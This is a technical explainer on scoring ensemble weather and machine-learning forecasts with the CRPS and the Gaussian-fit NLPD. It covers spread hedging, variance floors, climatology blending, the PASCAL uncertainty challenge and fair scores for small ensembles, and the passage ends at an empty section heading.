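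### Where the ordinary logarithmic score breaks the pattern

The ordinary logarithmic score uses the forecast's own density instead of a fitted normal curve. The two scores are identical for normal forecasts, but for other shapes the penalty for a wrong scale depends on the distribution family. The table gives the excess in nats for four families.

| Family | Half the correct scale | Double the correct scale |
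|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Laplace | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Cauchy | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Inverse gamma (shape 1) | 0.19 | 0.31 |

For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, the excess is ln r + 1/r − 1, which is larger for the narrow forecast. Buchweitz and Romano state the opposite for this case in their discussion of simulated data, but that contradicts both their own theorem and the formula. The theorem also covers the exponential, gamma and Weibull scale families, where the logarithmic score again penalises underestimating the scale more than overestimating it.

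The inverse gamma distribution reverses the pattern. It describes a positive quantity whose reciprocal follows a gamma distribution, and it has a long upper tail and a steep edge near zero. If the forecast scale is too large, this edge moves up past outcomes that occur, and the forecast gives them almost no density. For shape 1, the logarithmic score's excess is r − 1 − ln r, which is the exponential family's formula with r replaced by 1/r. The formulas are related this way because the excess does not change when we relabel the outcomes, for example by replacing each one with its reciprocal, but taking reciprocals turns a scale that is too large into one that is too small.

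The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. *A closed-form formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Cauchy distributions* (2019) gives an excess that, for two curves with the same centre, reduces to 2 ln[(1 + r)/(2√r)], which is the same at r and 1/r. The companion paper *On the Kullback-Leibler divergence between location-scale densities* (2019) gives the Rayleigh distribution as an example where this symmetry fails. The Cauchy case has little bearing on the two scores compared here, because its expected CRPS is infinite and the variance of an ensemble drawn from it does not converge as members are added.

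The Gaussian-fit NLPD and the ordinary logarithmic score can disagree about which of two forecasts is worse. For outcomes with an inverse gamma distribution of shape 3, the ordinary logarithmic score gives an excess of 0.58 nats at half the correct scale and 0.92 at double, while the Gaussian-fit NLPD gives 1.31 and 0.44. These numbers reflect errors in the mean as well as the spread, because scaling an inverse gamma distribution changes both. The Gaussian fit replaces the distribution's steep edge near zero with the symmetrical tails of a normal curve, which penalise narrowness.

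The logarithmic score penalises underestimating the spread of a normal curve more than overestimating it, but this can reverse for parameters other than scale. For a count that follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 5, the penalty is 1.53 nats for forecasting an average of 10 and 0.97 nats for forecasting 2.5.

### Shading the spread when the true spread is uncertain

These asymmetries matter to a forecaster who is unsure of the spread. Suppose temperatures have varied around the forecast mean with a standard deviation of 1 °C for years, but the forecaster suspects that next season's standard deviation will be either 0.5 °C or 2 °C, each equally likely. They have to issue one normal curve for the whole season. Both scores favor a standard deviation larger than 1 °C, even though 1 °C matches the past data and is midway between the two possibilities in ratio terms.

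For the NLPD, the best variance is the average of the possible variances, (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125, or a standard deviation of 1.46 °C. For the CRPS, the best standard deviation is 1.15 °C, found by setting the slope of the expected score to zero.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS (°C) | Expected NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 °C | 0.774 | 1.98 |
| Normal, 1.15 °C | 0.772 | 1.86 |
| Normal, 1.46 °C | 0.780 | 1.80 |
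| Half the members from each possible distribution | 0.764 | 1.80 |

The CRPS rewards extra width here because the forecast is fixed and the spread of the outcomes varies. When the true spread is fixed instead, the CRPS penalises a forecast with double the correct spread more than one with half. With a forecast spread of 1 °C, the excess CRPS is 0.092 °C if the true spread is 2 °C and 0.046 °C if it is 0.5 °C. The more variable season contributes more to the average, so the best forecast moves towards it. The NLPD rewards extra width because it heavily penalises forecasts that are too narrow, and a spread of 1 °C is too narrow in the more variable season.

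Buchweitz and Romano call this hedging, which means departing from one's honest opinion as insurance against being wrong. They assume, as in this example, that the future scale is as likely to be a given factor above the past scale as the same factor below it. They then derive whether a forecaster should raise or lower the scale for several scores and distribution families. For normal forecasts, both the CRPS and the logarithmic score reward widening. For an exponential distribution, however, the quadratic score rewards a narrower forecast, while the CRPS rewards a wider one. Under the logarithmic score, the best single inverse gamma forecast is also narrower than the past scale suggests.

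The result favors widening the spread, but a forecaster who knows only that the change is equally likely to go either way cannot calculate how much to widen it. Widening too far can make the score worse. In the table, the spread that gives the best NLPD gives a worse CRPS than no adjustment.

These results are consistent with propriety, because the true distribution of the outcomes still has the best expected score. If the spread is equally likely to be 0.5 °C or 2 °C, the true distribution is an equal mixture of two normal curves, with a higher peak and heavier tails than a normal curve with the same variance. An ensemble with half its members from each curve represents this mixture, and its expected CRPS of 0.764 °C is the lowest in the table. The forecaster gains by adjusting the spread only because they must choose a single normal curve instead of the mixture.

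The mixture ties with the 1.46 °C normal forecast under the NLPD, because the two have the same mean and variance.

Whether such shading is dishonest depends on what the forecaster believes. Someone who assigns probabilities to both kinds of season believes in the mixture, and a wider normal curve approximates that belief better than the 1 °C curve does. The term "hedging" fits better if the forecaster firmly believes in 1 °C and widens the forecast only in case they are wrong. Buchweitz and his co-authors argue that forecasts in practice rarely express a person's full beliefs, because the models behind them are imperfect, so propriety alone gives such a forecaster no formal reason to report the 1 °C curve.

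### Shading the spread when the mean is wrong

A biased forecast mean also makes a wider spread score better. If the mean is too high by a constant bτ, the average squared error is τ²(1 + b²), and the NLPD is lowest when the forecast variance equals this value. For a bias as large as τ, the best spread ratio is √2, or about 1.41. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020) derive the corresponding formula for the CRPS, which is lowest at a ratio of about 1.47 for the same bias.

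Biases of this size do occur. *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, by Leutbecher and Haiden in the ECMWF newsletter, describes a model upgrade that worsened the CRPS for tropical temperatures high in the atmosphere by several percent. The bias there was about as large as the standard deviation of the ensemble mean's error. By their formula, a change in bias of less than 0.1 °C accounts for 86% of the deterioration, and the spread accounts for less than 0.1%.

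The CRPS of the uncorrected forecasts is the main measure that guides the development of ECMWF's medium-range forecasts. Leutbecher and Haiden warn that developers who rely on it alone will end up with ensembles that have too much spread. Users who then correct the bias are left with forecasts that are too wide. They recommend also calculating the CRPS after removing the bias, so that extra spread can no longer compensate for a wrong mean.

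## What happens when the members agree?

When every member of an ensemble has the same value, the empirical CRPS equals the absolute error and the Gaussian-fit NLPD is undefined. When the members differ very slightly, the NLPD is defined but can reach hundreds or thousands of nats. The table shows this for five evenly spaced members centred on 20 °C. Its first row is the ensemble of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C from the earlier examples.

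| Gap between neighbours (°C) | CRPS (°C), outcome 21 | NLPD (nats), outcome 21 | CRPS (°C), outcome 20 | NLPD (nats), outcome 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 19.07 | 0.04 | −0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 1,997 | 0.004 | −3.23 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | none |

As the members converge on 20 °C, the CRPS smoothly approaches the distance between the outcome and 20 °C. In general, if every member lies within a distance δ of some value c, the CRPS is within δ of |y − c|, because the ensemble's distribution function can differ from a single step at c only within δ of c.

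Each halving of the ensemble standard deviation s lowers the width term of the NLPD by 0.69 nats but quadruples the error term. If the ensemble mean misses by e, the NLPD is lowest when s equals |e|, where it is 1.42 + ln |e|. As s shrinks toward zero, the error term dominates and the score rises without limit. If the mean is exactly right, the error term is zero and the score falls without limit as s shrinks. At s = 0 the formula divides by zero.

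### Point forecasts under the CRPS

The CRPS of a point forecast, averaged over an archive, is the mean absolute error (MAE). Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, where they use the CRPS to score both a single ECMWF run and a set of 50 runs for two Swiss storms.

Comparing the two kinds of forecast shows how much a forecaster loses by leaving out the uncertainty. Suppose three forecasters all know that the outcome follows a standard normal distribution.

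| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw from the distribution | 1.128 | 2/√π |
| The median, 0 | 0.798 | √(2/π) |
| The full distribution | 0.564 | 1/√π |

For any distribution with a finite mean, the random draw scores exactly twice as badly, on average, as the full distribution. The average distance between the draw and the outcome equals the average distance between two draws, and the CRPS of the full distribution subtracts half of that distance. A single run of a very good weather model resembles the random draw, so its MAE can look poor even if the model's distribution of possible weather is perfect.

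The median is the best point forecast under the CRPS. If we raise a point forecast slightly, its error shrinks by that amount for every outcome above it and grows by the same amount for every outcome below it. So raising the forecast helps while more than half of the outcomes are above it, and lowering it helps while more than half are below. Under squared error, the best point forecast is the mean, because large misses count for more.

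The difference matters for skewed quantities such as rainfall. Suppose tomorrow's rainfall has ten equally likely outcomes, six of 0 mm and one each of 2, 5, 8 and 25 mm. The median is 0 mm and the mean is 4 mm.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS (mm) | Expected squared error of the forecast's mean (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 4.0 | 71.8 |
| 4 mm | 5.2 | 55.8 |
| All ten amounts as members | 3.1 | 55.8 |

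The point forecast of no rain has a better CRPS than the forecast of 4 mm but a worse squared error. The full ensemble has the best CRPS and ties for the best squared error, so only a forecaster who must issue a single number needs to know which score will be used.

### Point forecasts under the NLPD

To give a point forecast an NLPD, we must assume a standard deviation σ. If σ is the same for every case, the width term is constant and the error term is the squared error multiplied by a constant. The NLPD therefore ranks point forecasts as the mean squared error does, and the best point forecast is the mean. In the rain example, with σ set to 7.47 mm, the forecast of 4 mm has an expected NLPD of 3.43 nats and the forecast of 0 mm has 3.57.

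The 4 mm forecast has its lowest average NLPD when σ is 7.47 mm, the square root of its expected squared error of 55.8 mm². The average NLPD is then 1.42 plus the logarithm of the root mean squared error. In practice σ should come from past errors, because fitting it to the outcomes under test makes the forecast look better than it is. The CRPS has no such parameter, but the assumed σ adds an estimate of uncertainty that the point forecast lacks.

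### Five nearly identical members

Suppose the members are 20, 20, 20, 20 and 20.1 °C. Their mean is 20.02 °C. Four of the squared deviations are 0.0004 and the fifth is 0.0064, so the variance is 0.008/4 = 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.045 °C.

If the thermometer reads 21 °C, the average distance from the members to the outcome is 0.98. The spread term subtracts 0.016, which leaves a CRPS of 0.96 °C. The NLPD is

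0.92 − 3.11 + 0.98² / (2 × 0.002) = 0.92 − 3.11 + 240.10 = 237.9

A one-degree error is ordinary for a temperature forecast, but here it is 22 times the fitted standard deviation. The negative log predictive density includes a penalty proportional to the square of that ratio.

If the thermometer (such as a digital one) instead reads 20.02 °C, the CRPS is 0.016 °C and the NLPD is −2.19 nats. This hit lowers the NLPD by 3.8 nats from the 1.58 nats of the original ensemble with an outcome of 21 °C. The miss raises it by 236 nats, so it would take 63 hits to offset one miss.

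The size of the penalty depends on tiny differences between members. If the fifth member were 20.01 °C instead of 20.1 °C, the NLPD for an outcome of 21 °C would be 24,896 nats, about a hundred times larger, while the CRPS would rise only from 0.964 to 0.996 °C. Storing forecasts from the same model runs to two decimal places instead of one could therefore give very different NLPDs.

One such case can greatly raise the average NLPD. Suppose the outcome is 21 °C on each of 100 days, and the forecast is the original ensemble from 18 to 22 °C on 99 of them and the five nearly identical members on the other. Compared with using the original ensemble on all 100 days, that one day raises the average CRPS from 0.600 to 0.604 °C and the average NLPD from 1.58 to 3.94 nats.

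A nearly useless forecast could beat the ensembles' average NLPD of 3.94 nats. A normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 20 °C, which puts about 95% of its probability between −20 and 60 °C, would average 3.92 nats if issued on all 100 days. Its average CRPS would be 4.7 °C, nearly eight times the ensembles' average. If the archive had contained 10,000 ordinary days instead of 99, the one miss would have added only 0.02 nats to the ensembles' average NLPD, so a modeller should look at the largest individual penalties before trusting the average.

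The NLPD can also give implausibly large rewards when members agree. Suppose one system's members are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.001 mm of rain, another's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.0001 mm, and no rain falls. The NLPD is −6.7 nats for the first system and −9.0 for the second, a difference of ln 10, although the two forecasts are the same to anyone who uses them. In a dry climate this difference would recur on most days and could outweigh differences in how well the systems forecast actual rain. The CRPS of both systems is below 0.0001 mm.

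With very few members, near-agreement happens by chance often enough that the expected NLPD is infinite below four members, as the next section explains.

### Variance floors

A common fix is to set a minimum fitted standard deviation and use it whenever the ensemble's value is smaller. The table shows the effect of two such minimums on the nearly identical members.

| Floor on the standard deviation | NLPD for 21 °C | NLPD for 20.02 °C | Average over the 100 days |
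|---|---|---|---|
| None | 237.9 | −2.19 | 3.94 |
| 0.1 °C | 46.6 | −1.38 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 °C | 2.1 | 0.23 | 1.58 |

Neither floor changes the scores on the other 99 days, because their ensembles have a standard deviation of 1.58 °C. But the penalty for the miss is more than 20 times larger with one floor than with the other, so the modeller's choice of floor could change how two systems rank.

A floor of this kind keeps the score proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Suppose the scorer replaces the forecast's variance with a floor f² whenever the variance is smaller. The right mean is best whatever the variance, and with the right mean the expected NLPD rises steadily as the forecast variance v moves away from the outcomes' variance τ² in either direction. If τ² is at least f², the true distribution is scored with v = τ², the best value. If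 τ² is below f², the true distribution is scored with v = f², the best value the floor allows, because the expected NLPD rises as v increases above τ².

The Gaussian-fit NLPD is not strictly proper even without a floor, and a floor makes more forecasts tie. With a floor of 0.5 °C, a forecaster who correctly issues a standard deviation of 0.1 °C gets the same score as one who issues 0.4 °C with the same mean. Both have an expected NLPD of 0.25 nats, while the accurate forecaster would have −0.88 without the floor. A floor that applies to many cases therefore hides skill in the most predictable ones.

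Some software instead adds a small constant to every variance, which also prevents division by zero but makes the score improper. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 °C and the scorer adds 0.5² = 0.25 to each variance. An honest forecast is then scored with a variance of 1.25, and its expected score is 0.012 nats worse than the best possible. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation of 0.87 °C, because the variance of 0.75 becomes 1 after the addition. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the best report is no spread at all, and an honest forecast scores 0.097 nats worse.

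These losses are small, and nearly zero when the constant is much smaller than the true variance. With a constant of 0.1² and a true standard deviation of 1 °C, the loss is about 0.00002 nats. But the error always favours forecasts with too little spread, and it is largest for the sharp forecasts that the constant was meant to handle.

Adding a constant to the variance is correct if the constant represents measurement error and the forecaster predicted the true temperature. A forecast of the thermometer reading must also include the variance of the thermometer's error. The constant is then part of the forecast and should be estimated from the instrument.

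Measurement precision is also a sensible guide to the size of the floor. Observations from a thermometer accurate to about 0.2 °C cannot show whether a forecast standard deviation of 0.05 °C was justified. The floor should be the same for all competing systems and fixed before anyone sees the outcomes. Publishing results for two or three floors would show whether the ranking depends on the choice.

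### Capping the penalty and blending with climatology

Another fix is to set a minimum for the density itself. *MCD* (2022), a paper on a density estimation method, replaces any predicted density below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶ before taking the logarithm. This limits each case's negative log density to about 13.8 nats.

This score is not proper, because the adjusted density can integrate to more than 1. A forecaster gets the minimum density everywhere without using up any probability, so all the actual probability can go elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the unit. For temperatures in degrees, a minimum of 10⁻⁶ is tiny. For house prices in dollars with a standard deviation of 500,000, the correct normal density peaks at only 8 × 10⁻⁷ per dollar, which is below the minimum, so the correct forecast scores 13.8 nats for every outcome. A much too narrow forecast also scores 13.8 when it misses,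 but it gets a lower, better score when the outcome falls near its center.

Dividing the adjusted probabilities by their sum makes them a valid forecast again. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) checks the effect for TabPFN-3.5, a neural network for tabular data that splits the range of outcomes into bars and gives each a minimum probability. Dividing by the sum changed the score of a single case by at most 0.000028 nats on any benchmark. A minimum that small does no harm, provided its effect has been checked.

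Modellers could also drop the worst cases from the average. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *From Ensemble Forecasts to Predictive Distribution Functions*, accept such measures while a forecasting system is being tuned, but object to them in evaluation. Their argument comes from gambling. If a forecaster bets at odds set by a rival forecast, and stakes money in proportion to their own forecast probabilities, the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the rate at which the forecaster's fortune grows. Leaving out the worst scores amounts to cancelling the worst losses, and Bröcker and Smith point out that casinos and energy markets, unlike some sports, do not let people discard their worst results.

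Dropping cases also changes which forecast scores best. If outcomes are normal and the scorer discards the worst 1% of cases, the spread that gives the lowest average NLPD is about 4% too narrow, because the discarded cases are farthest from the mean.

Bröcker and Smith prefer to blend each forecast with climatology, the long-run distribution of past outcomes. If p is the forecast density, q is the climatological density and w is the weight on climatology, the blended density is

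r(y) = (1 − w) p(y) + w q(y)

Since r is at least w q, the penalty is at most −ln q(y) − ln w, so a blended forecast is never more than −ln w worse than climatology. For ECMWF's 51-member temperature forecasts ten days ahead, Bröcker and Smith found the best weight to be 0.051, which limits the loss to just under 3 nats. Blending also adds little penalty when the forecast is good, because r is at least (1 − w) p and the extra penalty is therefore at most −ln(1 − w), or about 0.05 nats at this weight.

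Blending the forecast from the nearly identical members with a climatology (mean 18 °C, standard deviation 4 °C, weight 0.05) reduces the penalty for 21 °C from 237.9 to 5.6 nats. The score for 20.02 °C hardly changes, going from −2.19 to −2.14 nats. Using the same blend on all 100 days lowers their average from 3.94 to 1.65 nats.

The blend keeps the sharp peak that a variance floor removes and adds a low, wide base under it. The blend is not a normal curve, so its logarithmic score is not a Gaussian-fit NLPD. A single normal curve fitted to the blend has a standard deviation of about 1 °C. Under that curve, the penalty for 21 °C falls further, to 1.5 nats, but the score for 20.02 °C rises to 0.92 nats, which removes most of the reward for a precise forecast.

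A forecaster who blends in climatology issues a more cautious forecast, and the score stays proper. But if a contest organiser blends every entry with the same climatology, forecasters have a reason to submit a narrower distribution than they believe, just as they do when the organiser adds a constant to the variance. Climatology also gives little protection against an outcome outside the historical record, where its density q may be close to zero.

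### The PASCAL challenge

A machine-learning contest in 2004 and 2005 showed what competitors do when the NLPD decides the ranking. The editors' *Preface* to the proceedings explains that researchers disagreed about how to produce and evaluate estimates of uncertainty, and that the contest let rival approaches compete directly. Twenty groups entered before the deadline of 11 December 2004. The contest had two classification tasks and three regression tasks, in which the target was a number. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes scoring entries with both ordinary losses for point predictions and new ones for probabilistic predictions. In regression, the probabilistic loss was the NLPD of the density each group submitted, with no normal curve fitted.

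Jukka Kohonen and Jukka Suomela of the University of Helsinki came first in one regression task, second in another and last in the third. *Lessons Learned in the Challenge* (Kohonen and Suomela, 2005) explains all three results, and the score played a large part in each.

Kohonen and Suomela won the Outaouais task with an NLPD of −0.88, against −0.65 for the runner-up. Their mean squared error was 0.056, while some other competitors reached 0.038. They had noticed that 23 of the 37 input variables sorted the data into about 3,500 small groups, nearly all of which contained both training and test cases. To predict a target, they took the nearest known case in the same group and added the errors that such predictions had made in the past. The resulting distributions had far heavier tails than a normal curve. The NLPD succeeded as a score here because it rewarded a better account of the uncertainty,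 which squared error does not measure. Even so, Kohonen and Suomela asked, "Did we model the phenomenon or abuse the data set?"

In the Gaze task, where they came second, the targets were whole numbers from 122 to 1000. They split a normal curve around a point prediction into six brackets, then replaced the highest bracket with peaks on the whole numbers, each 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide with a density of 1.5 × 10¹⁰. Standard computer arithmetic can barely represent a narrower interval for numbers of that size. Each peak contained only 0.3% of the probability, but a target that fell on one scored −23.4 nats.

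Such a score hardly depends on skill at predicting the target. Someone who knew only that the targets were whole numbers in this range could give each of the 879 possibilities an equal peak of the same width and score −22.5 nats every time. Narrower peaks would improve the score further, up to the limit of the computer's precision. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, always centred within one unit of the target, could not score below 0.92 nats.

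These peaks barely improve the CRPS. Rounding a smooth distribution to whole numbers moves no probability by more than half a unit, so each of the two terms of the CRPS changes by at most half a unit, which is negligible on a scale from 122 to 1000.

*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) gives a simpler case of the same problem, a hypothetical test kit that returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The correct model, with these probabilities, has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.33 nats. A normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 is plainly wrong but has a lower penalty, 0.27. The comparison is invalid because one number comes from probabilities and the other from a density. Expressing the readings in a unit a thousand times larger would improve the normal curve's score by another 6.9 nats but would not change the correct model's score.

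A model can also produce a spike by accident. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) tests methods on a dataset where about half the targets were 0. One method corrects forecasts with a step function, and its log-likelihood became very high if a step happened to fall at or very near 0. Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2023), in *C2FAR*, call the problem "apparently not well appreciated in forecasting", although researchers who model images know it well. They point out that even continuous measurements have repeated values when stored to a fixed number of decimal places.

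The usual remedy is to add random noise to the targets, for instance a number between 0 and 1 to each whole number. A narrow peak then covers very few of the noisy targets. The average logarithm of a density over an interval one unit long cannot exceed the logarithm of the probability in that interval, so the average NLPD can no longer fall below zero. Bergsma and colleagues note that the modeller must know in advance which targets are discrete, and that adding noise loses some precision. Their own method divides the range into bins, which limits how narrow a peak can become.

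A Gaussian-fit NLPD is much harder to exploit, because the fitted curve has only one peak. Placing members on many whole numbers produces a wide normal curve. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of τ given everything the forecaster knows, the expected score cannot be lower than 1.42 + ln τ. Very low scores are possible only where the outcome is nearly certain, as on the dry days, and a variance floor limits how low they can go.

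Kohonen and Suomela concluded that future contests should use the CRPS instead of the NLPD, or alongside it. They accepted that both scores are proper, but argued that this does not ensure that the best method wins. Besides the problem with peaks, they objected that the NLPD does not account for how far the forecast probability lies from the target (a general issue discussed in a later section). They also wanted contestants to be able to submit a forecast as a list of numbers, which the CRPS can score directly.

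Their last place in the Stereopsis task is weaker evidence against the NLPD. The data appeared to come from a target that moved between ten parallel surfaces in front of two cameras. Kohonen and Suomela first decided which surface each case belonged to, then predicted its exact distance with a narrow normal distribution. They predicted 499 of the 500 test cases well but put one on the wrong surface, which gave them a huge NLPD. An error of 100 standard deviations, for example, would add about 5,000 nats to the total, or 10 nats per case over 500 cases.

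With the CRPS, the mistake would have added its distance divided by 500 to the average score, and they would probably have placed much higher. But the NLPD penalized a real fault. Their method had classified every validation case correctly, and they took this to mean that it could not fail, which they later called their fatal mistake. If they had spread 1% of the probability over the other nine surfaces, with equally good normal curves on each, the wrong classification would have added about 6.8 nats once and the other 499 cases 0.01 nats each, raising the average penalty by only 0.02 nats per case.

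## How does the number of members change what each score rewards?

For a small ensemble, the empirical CRPS rewards too little spread and the Gaussian-fit NLPD rewards too much. Suppose the outcomes are normal and an ensemble has five members drawn from a normal distribution with the right mean. The expected CRPS is lowest when the standard deviation of that distribution is 0.69 times the correct value, and the expected NLPD is lowest when it is 1.41 times the correct value. With fifty members, these ratios are 0.96 and 1.02.

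These ratios describe the distribution behind the ensemble, not the members themselves. The members are the runs that a weather centre had time to compute. Siegert and his co-authors treat them as independent random draws from that distribution, which an infinitely large ensemble would reveal. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considers this a good approximation for many weather and climate ensembles. The models are chaotic enough to scatter the runs even if forecasters choose the starting states systematically.

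### The between-member term of the CRPS

The empirical CRPS subtracts half the average distance between members, counting all m² ordered pairs. In m of those pairs a member meets itself, at distance zero, so the average is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/m. If X and X′ are independent draws from the underlying distribution, then for a given outcome y

expected empirical CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ (1 − 1/m) E|X − X′|

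The CRPS of the distribution itself subtracts the full ½E|X − X′|. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, prove that the ensemble's expected score is therefore higher (worse) by E|X − X′|/(2m). This difference does not depend on the outcomes, and it is smaller for sharp forecasts than for wide ones.

If the outcome and the m ensemble members come from the same distribution, the expected empirical CRPS is 1 + 1/m times the expected CRPS of the distribution. With one member it is twice as large, matching the result for a single random draw in the comparison of point forecasts. With five members it is 20% worse than the distribution's, and with ECMWF's 51 members about 2% worse.

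The missing factor also changes the best spread. Widening the distribution adds to the distance from members to outcome in full, but the subtracted term returns only a fraction k = 1 − 1/m of what it should. For normal members and outcomes with the same mean, spread ratio r and outcome standard deviation τ,

expected CRPS = τ [√(2/π) · √(1 + r²) − k r/√π]

The slope of this expression is zero when √2 · r/√(1 + r²) = k, which gives

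r² = k²/(2 − k²)

With a single member, k is zero and so is the best spread. The forecaster then does best by always issuing the median.

### Sampling error in the fitted variance

The NLPD uses the ensemble's mean and variance as estimates of the underlying mean μ and variance σ². Both estimates are right on average, but the NLPD depends on the logarithm and reciprocal of the fitted variance, and their averages differ from the logarithm and reciprocal of the true variance. For example, if the true variance is 1 and the fitted variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the fitted variance averages 1 but its reciprocal averages (2 + 0.67)/2 = 1.33. The NLPD's error term divides by the fitted variance, so it is too large on average.

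For normal members, Siegert and colleagues derive both effects exactly:

E[ln s²] = ln σ² + ψ((m − 1)/2) − ln((m − 1)/2)

E[(y − x̄)²/s²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (y − μ)²/σ² + (m − 1)/(m(m − 3))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is slightly less than the logarithm for large arguments. In the second formula, the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) comes from the reciprocal of the fitted variance, and the last term comes from the error in the fitted mean.

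With five members, the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is 2, so the penalty for missing the underlying mean doubles, which adds 0.5 nats for a distribution with the correct spread. The error in the fitted mean adds another 0.2, and the width term subtracts 0.14 because the logarithm of the fitted variance is too low on average. The total is 0.56 nats, consistent with the gap of more than 0.5 nats that Siegert and his co-authors report from 100,000 simulated ensembles. For large ensembles, the gap is about 1/m nats.

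A wider distribution reduces the doubled penalty. Averaged over outcomes, the part of the NLPD that depends on σ is

ln σ + (m − 1)/(m − 3) · τ²/(2σ²)

and this is lowest when r² = (m − 1)/(m − 3).

| Members | Best spread ratio, CRPS | Best spread ratio, NLPD | Extra CRPS with correct spread | Extra NLPD with correct spread (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | none | 50% | infinite |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 25% | 1.19 |
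| 5 | 0.69 | 1.41 | 20% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 10% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 2% | 0.02 |

*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), an early version of the paper by Siegert and his co-authors, notes that two proper scores can favour ensembles with opposite faults. This can happen because propriety concerns how a score ranks forecast distributions, and here the forecaster issues a random sample.

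### Fewer than four members

The formula for the error term divides by zero at three members. The expected NLPD is infinite for two or three members, no matter how good the underlying distribution is.

This happens because the members sometimes nearly agree by chance. With three members drawn from a normal distribution, the fitted standard deviation is less than a tenth of the true one about 1% of the time, which makes the error term at least 100 times too large. It is less than a hundredth of the true one about 0.01% of the time, which makes the error term at least 10,000 times too large. Each further tenfold drop is 100 times rarer but makes the error term 100 times larger, so it adds as much to the average as the one before, and the average is infinite.

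With four members, the same two chances are about 0.14% and 0.00014%. Near-agreement now becomes rarer faster than the penalty for it grows, so the sum is finite.

The average NLPD over any real archive is finite unless all the members of some ensemble are exactly equal. But with three members, the average never settles as the archive grows, because sooner or later one case outweighs all the earlier ones. With four or five members, the expected NLPD is finite but its variance is infinite, so the average settles slowly and the usual standard errors are misleading. A floor on the ensemble variance removes the infinities, but the result then depends on the floor.

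Forecasts of several quantities at once need more members, because the fitted normal distribution also has to estimate the correlations. Leutbecher and Baran show that the expected logarithmic score for p quantities is finite only with more than p + 2 members, and that an accurate ensemble of m members has a handicap of about p(p + 3)/(4m) nats when m is large. Their exact formula gives a handicap of about 0.56 nats for a 100-member forecast of twelve quantities, the same as for a five-member forecast of one quantity.

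### Fair scores

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value over both the random members and the outcomes is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcomes. A fair score effectively evaluates the distribution the members are drawn from.

For the CRPS, it is enough to leave out the pairs that match a member with itself:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

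For members of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C and an outcome of 21 °C, the average distance from a member to the outcome is 1.4 °C, and the average distance between two different members is 2 °C. The fair CRPS is 1.4 − 2/2 = 0.4 °C, compared with 0.6 °C for the empirical CRPS.

The same idea can estimate the score at any other ensemble size. To estimate the score for M members from an ensemble of m, Ferro, Richardson and Weigel subtract (M − m)/(2Mm) times the average distance between different members. If the five temperatures came from a system that will issue 50 members in operation, the estimated score is 0.6 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.42 °C.

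The fair version of the NLPD, which Siegert and his co-authors call the fair Ignorance Score, shrinks the error term and adds a correction that depends only on m:

fair NLPD = ½ ln(2π) + ½ ln s² + ½ · (m − 3)/(m − 1) · (y − x̄)²/s² − ½ [ψ((m − 1)/2) − ln((m − 1)/2) + 1/m]

With five members, the adjustment halves the error term, and the last part adds 0.04 nats. An outcome of 21 °C scores 1.51 instead of 1.58, and 26 °C scores 5.01 instead of 8.58. But an outcome of 20 °C, exactly at the ensemble mean, scores 1.41 instead of 1.38. The adjustment lowers the penalty for a large miss, since the fitted variance may be too small by chance, and slightly reduces the reward for an outcome close to the ensemble mean.

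The table shows how the adjustments change a comparison of three forecasters. Each forecaster draws five members at random from a normal distribution with the correct mean, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation behind the members | Empirical CRPS | Fair CRPS | NLPD | Fair NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.658 | 0.580 | 2.71 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.677 | 0.564 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
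| 1.41 | 0.743 | 0.584 | 1.83 | 1.51 |

The unadjusted scores each rank a different wrong forecaster first. Both fair scores rank the correct forecaster first, but they still disagree about which of the others is worse, as they would with infinitely many members.

The fair CRPS works for members from any distribution with a finite mean, whereas the fair NLPD is exact only for normal members. Neither helps when there is only one member. Ferro proves that any fair score for one member gives the same expected value to every reasonable underlying distribution, so it can't distinguish between them. This is because, for any score of a single number, some number has the best expected score, and a forecaster who always issues that number does at least as well as one who draws from the true distribution.

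### The adjustments on real forecasts

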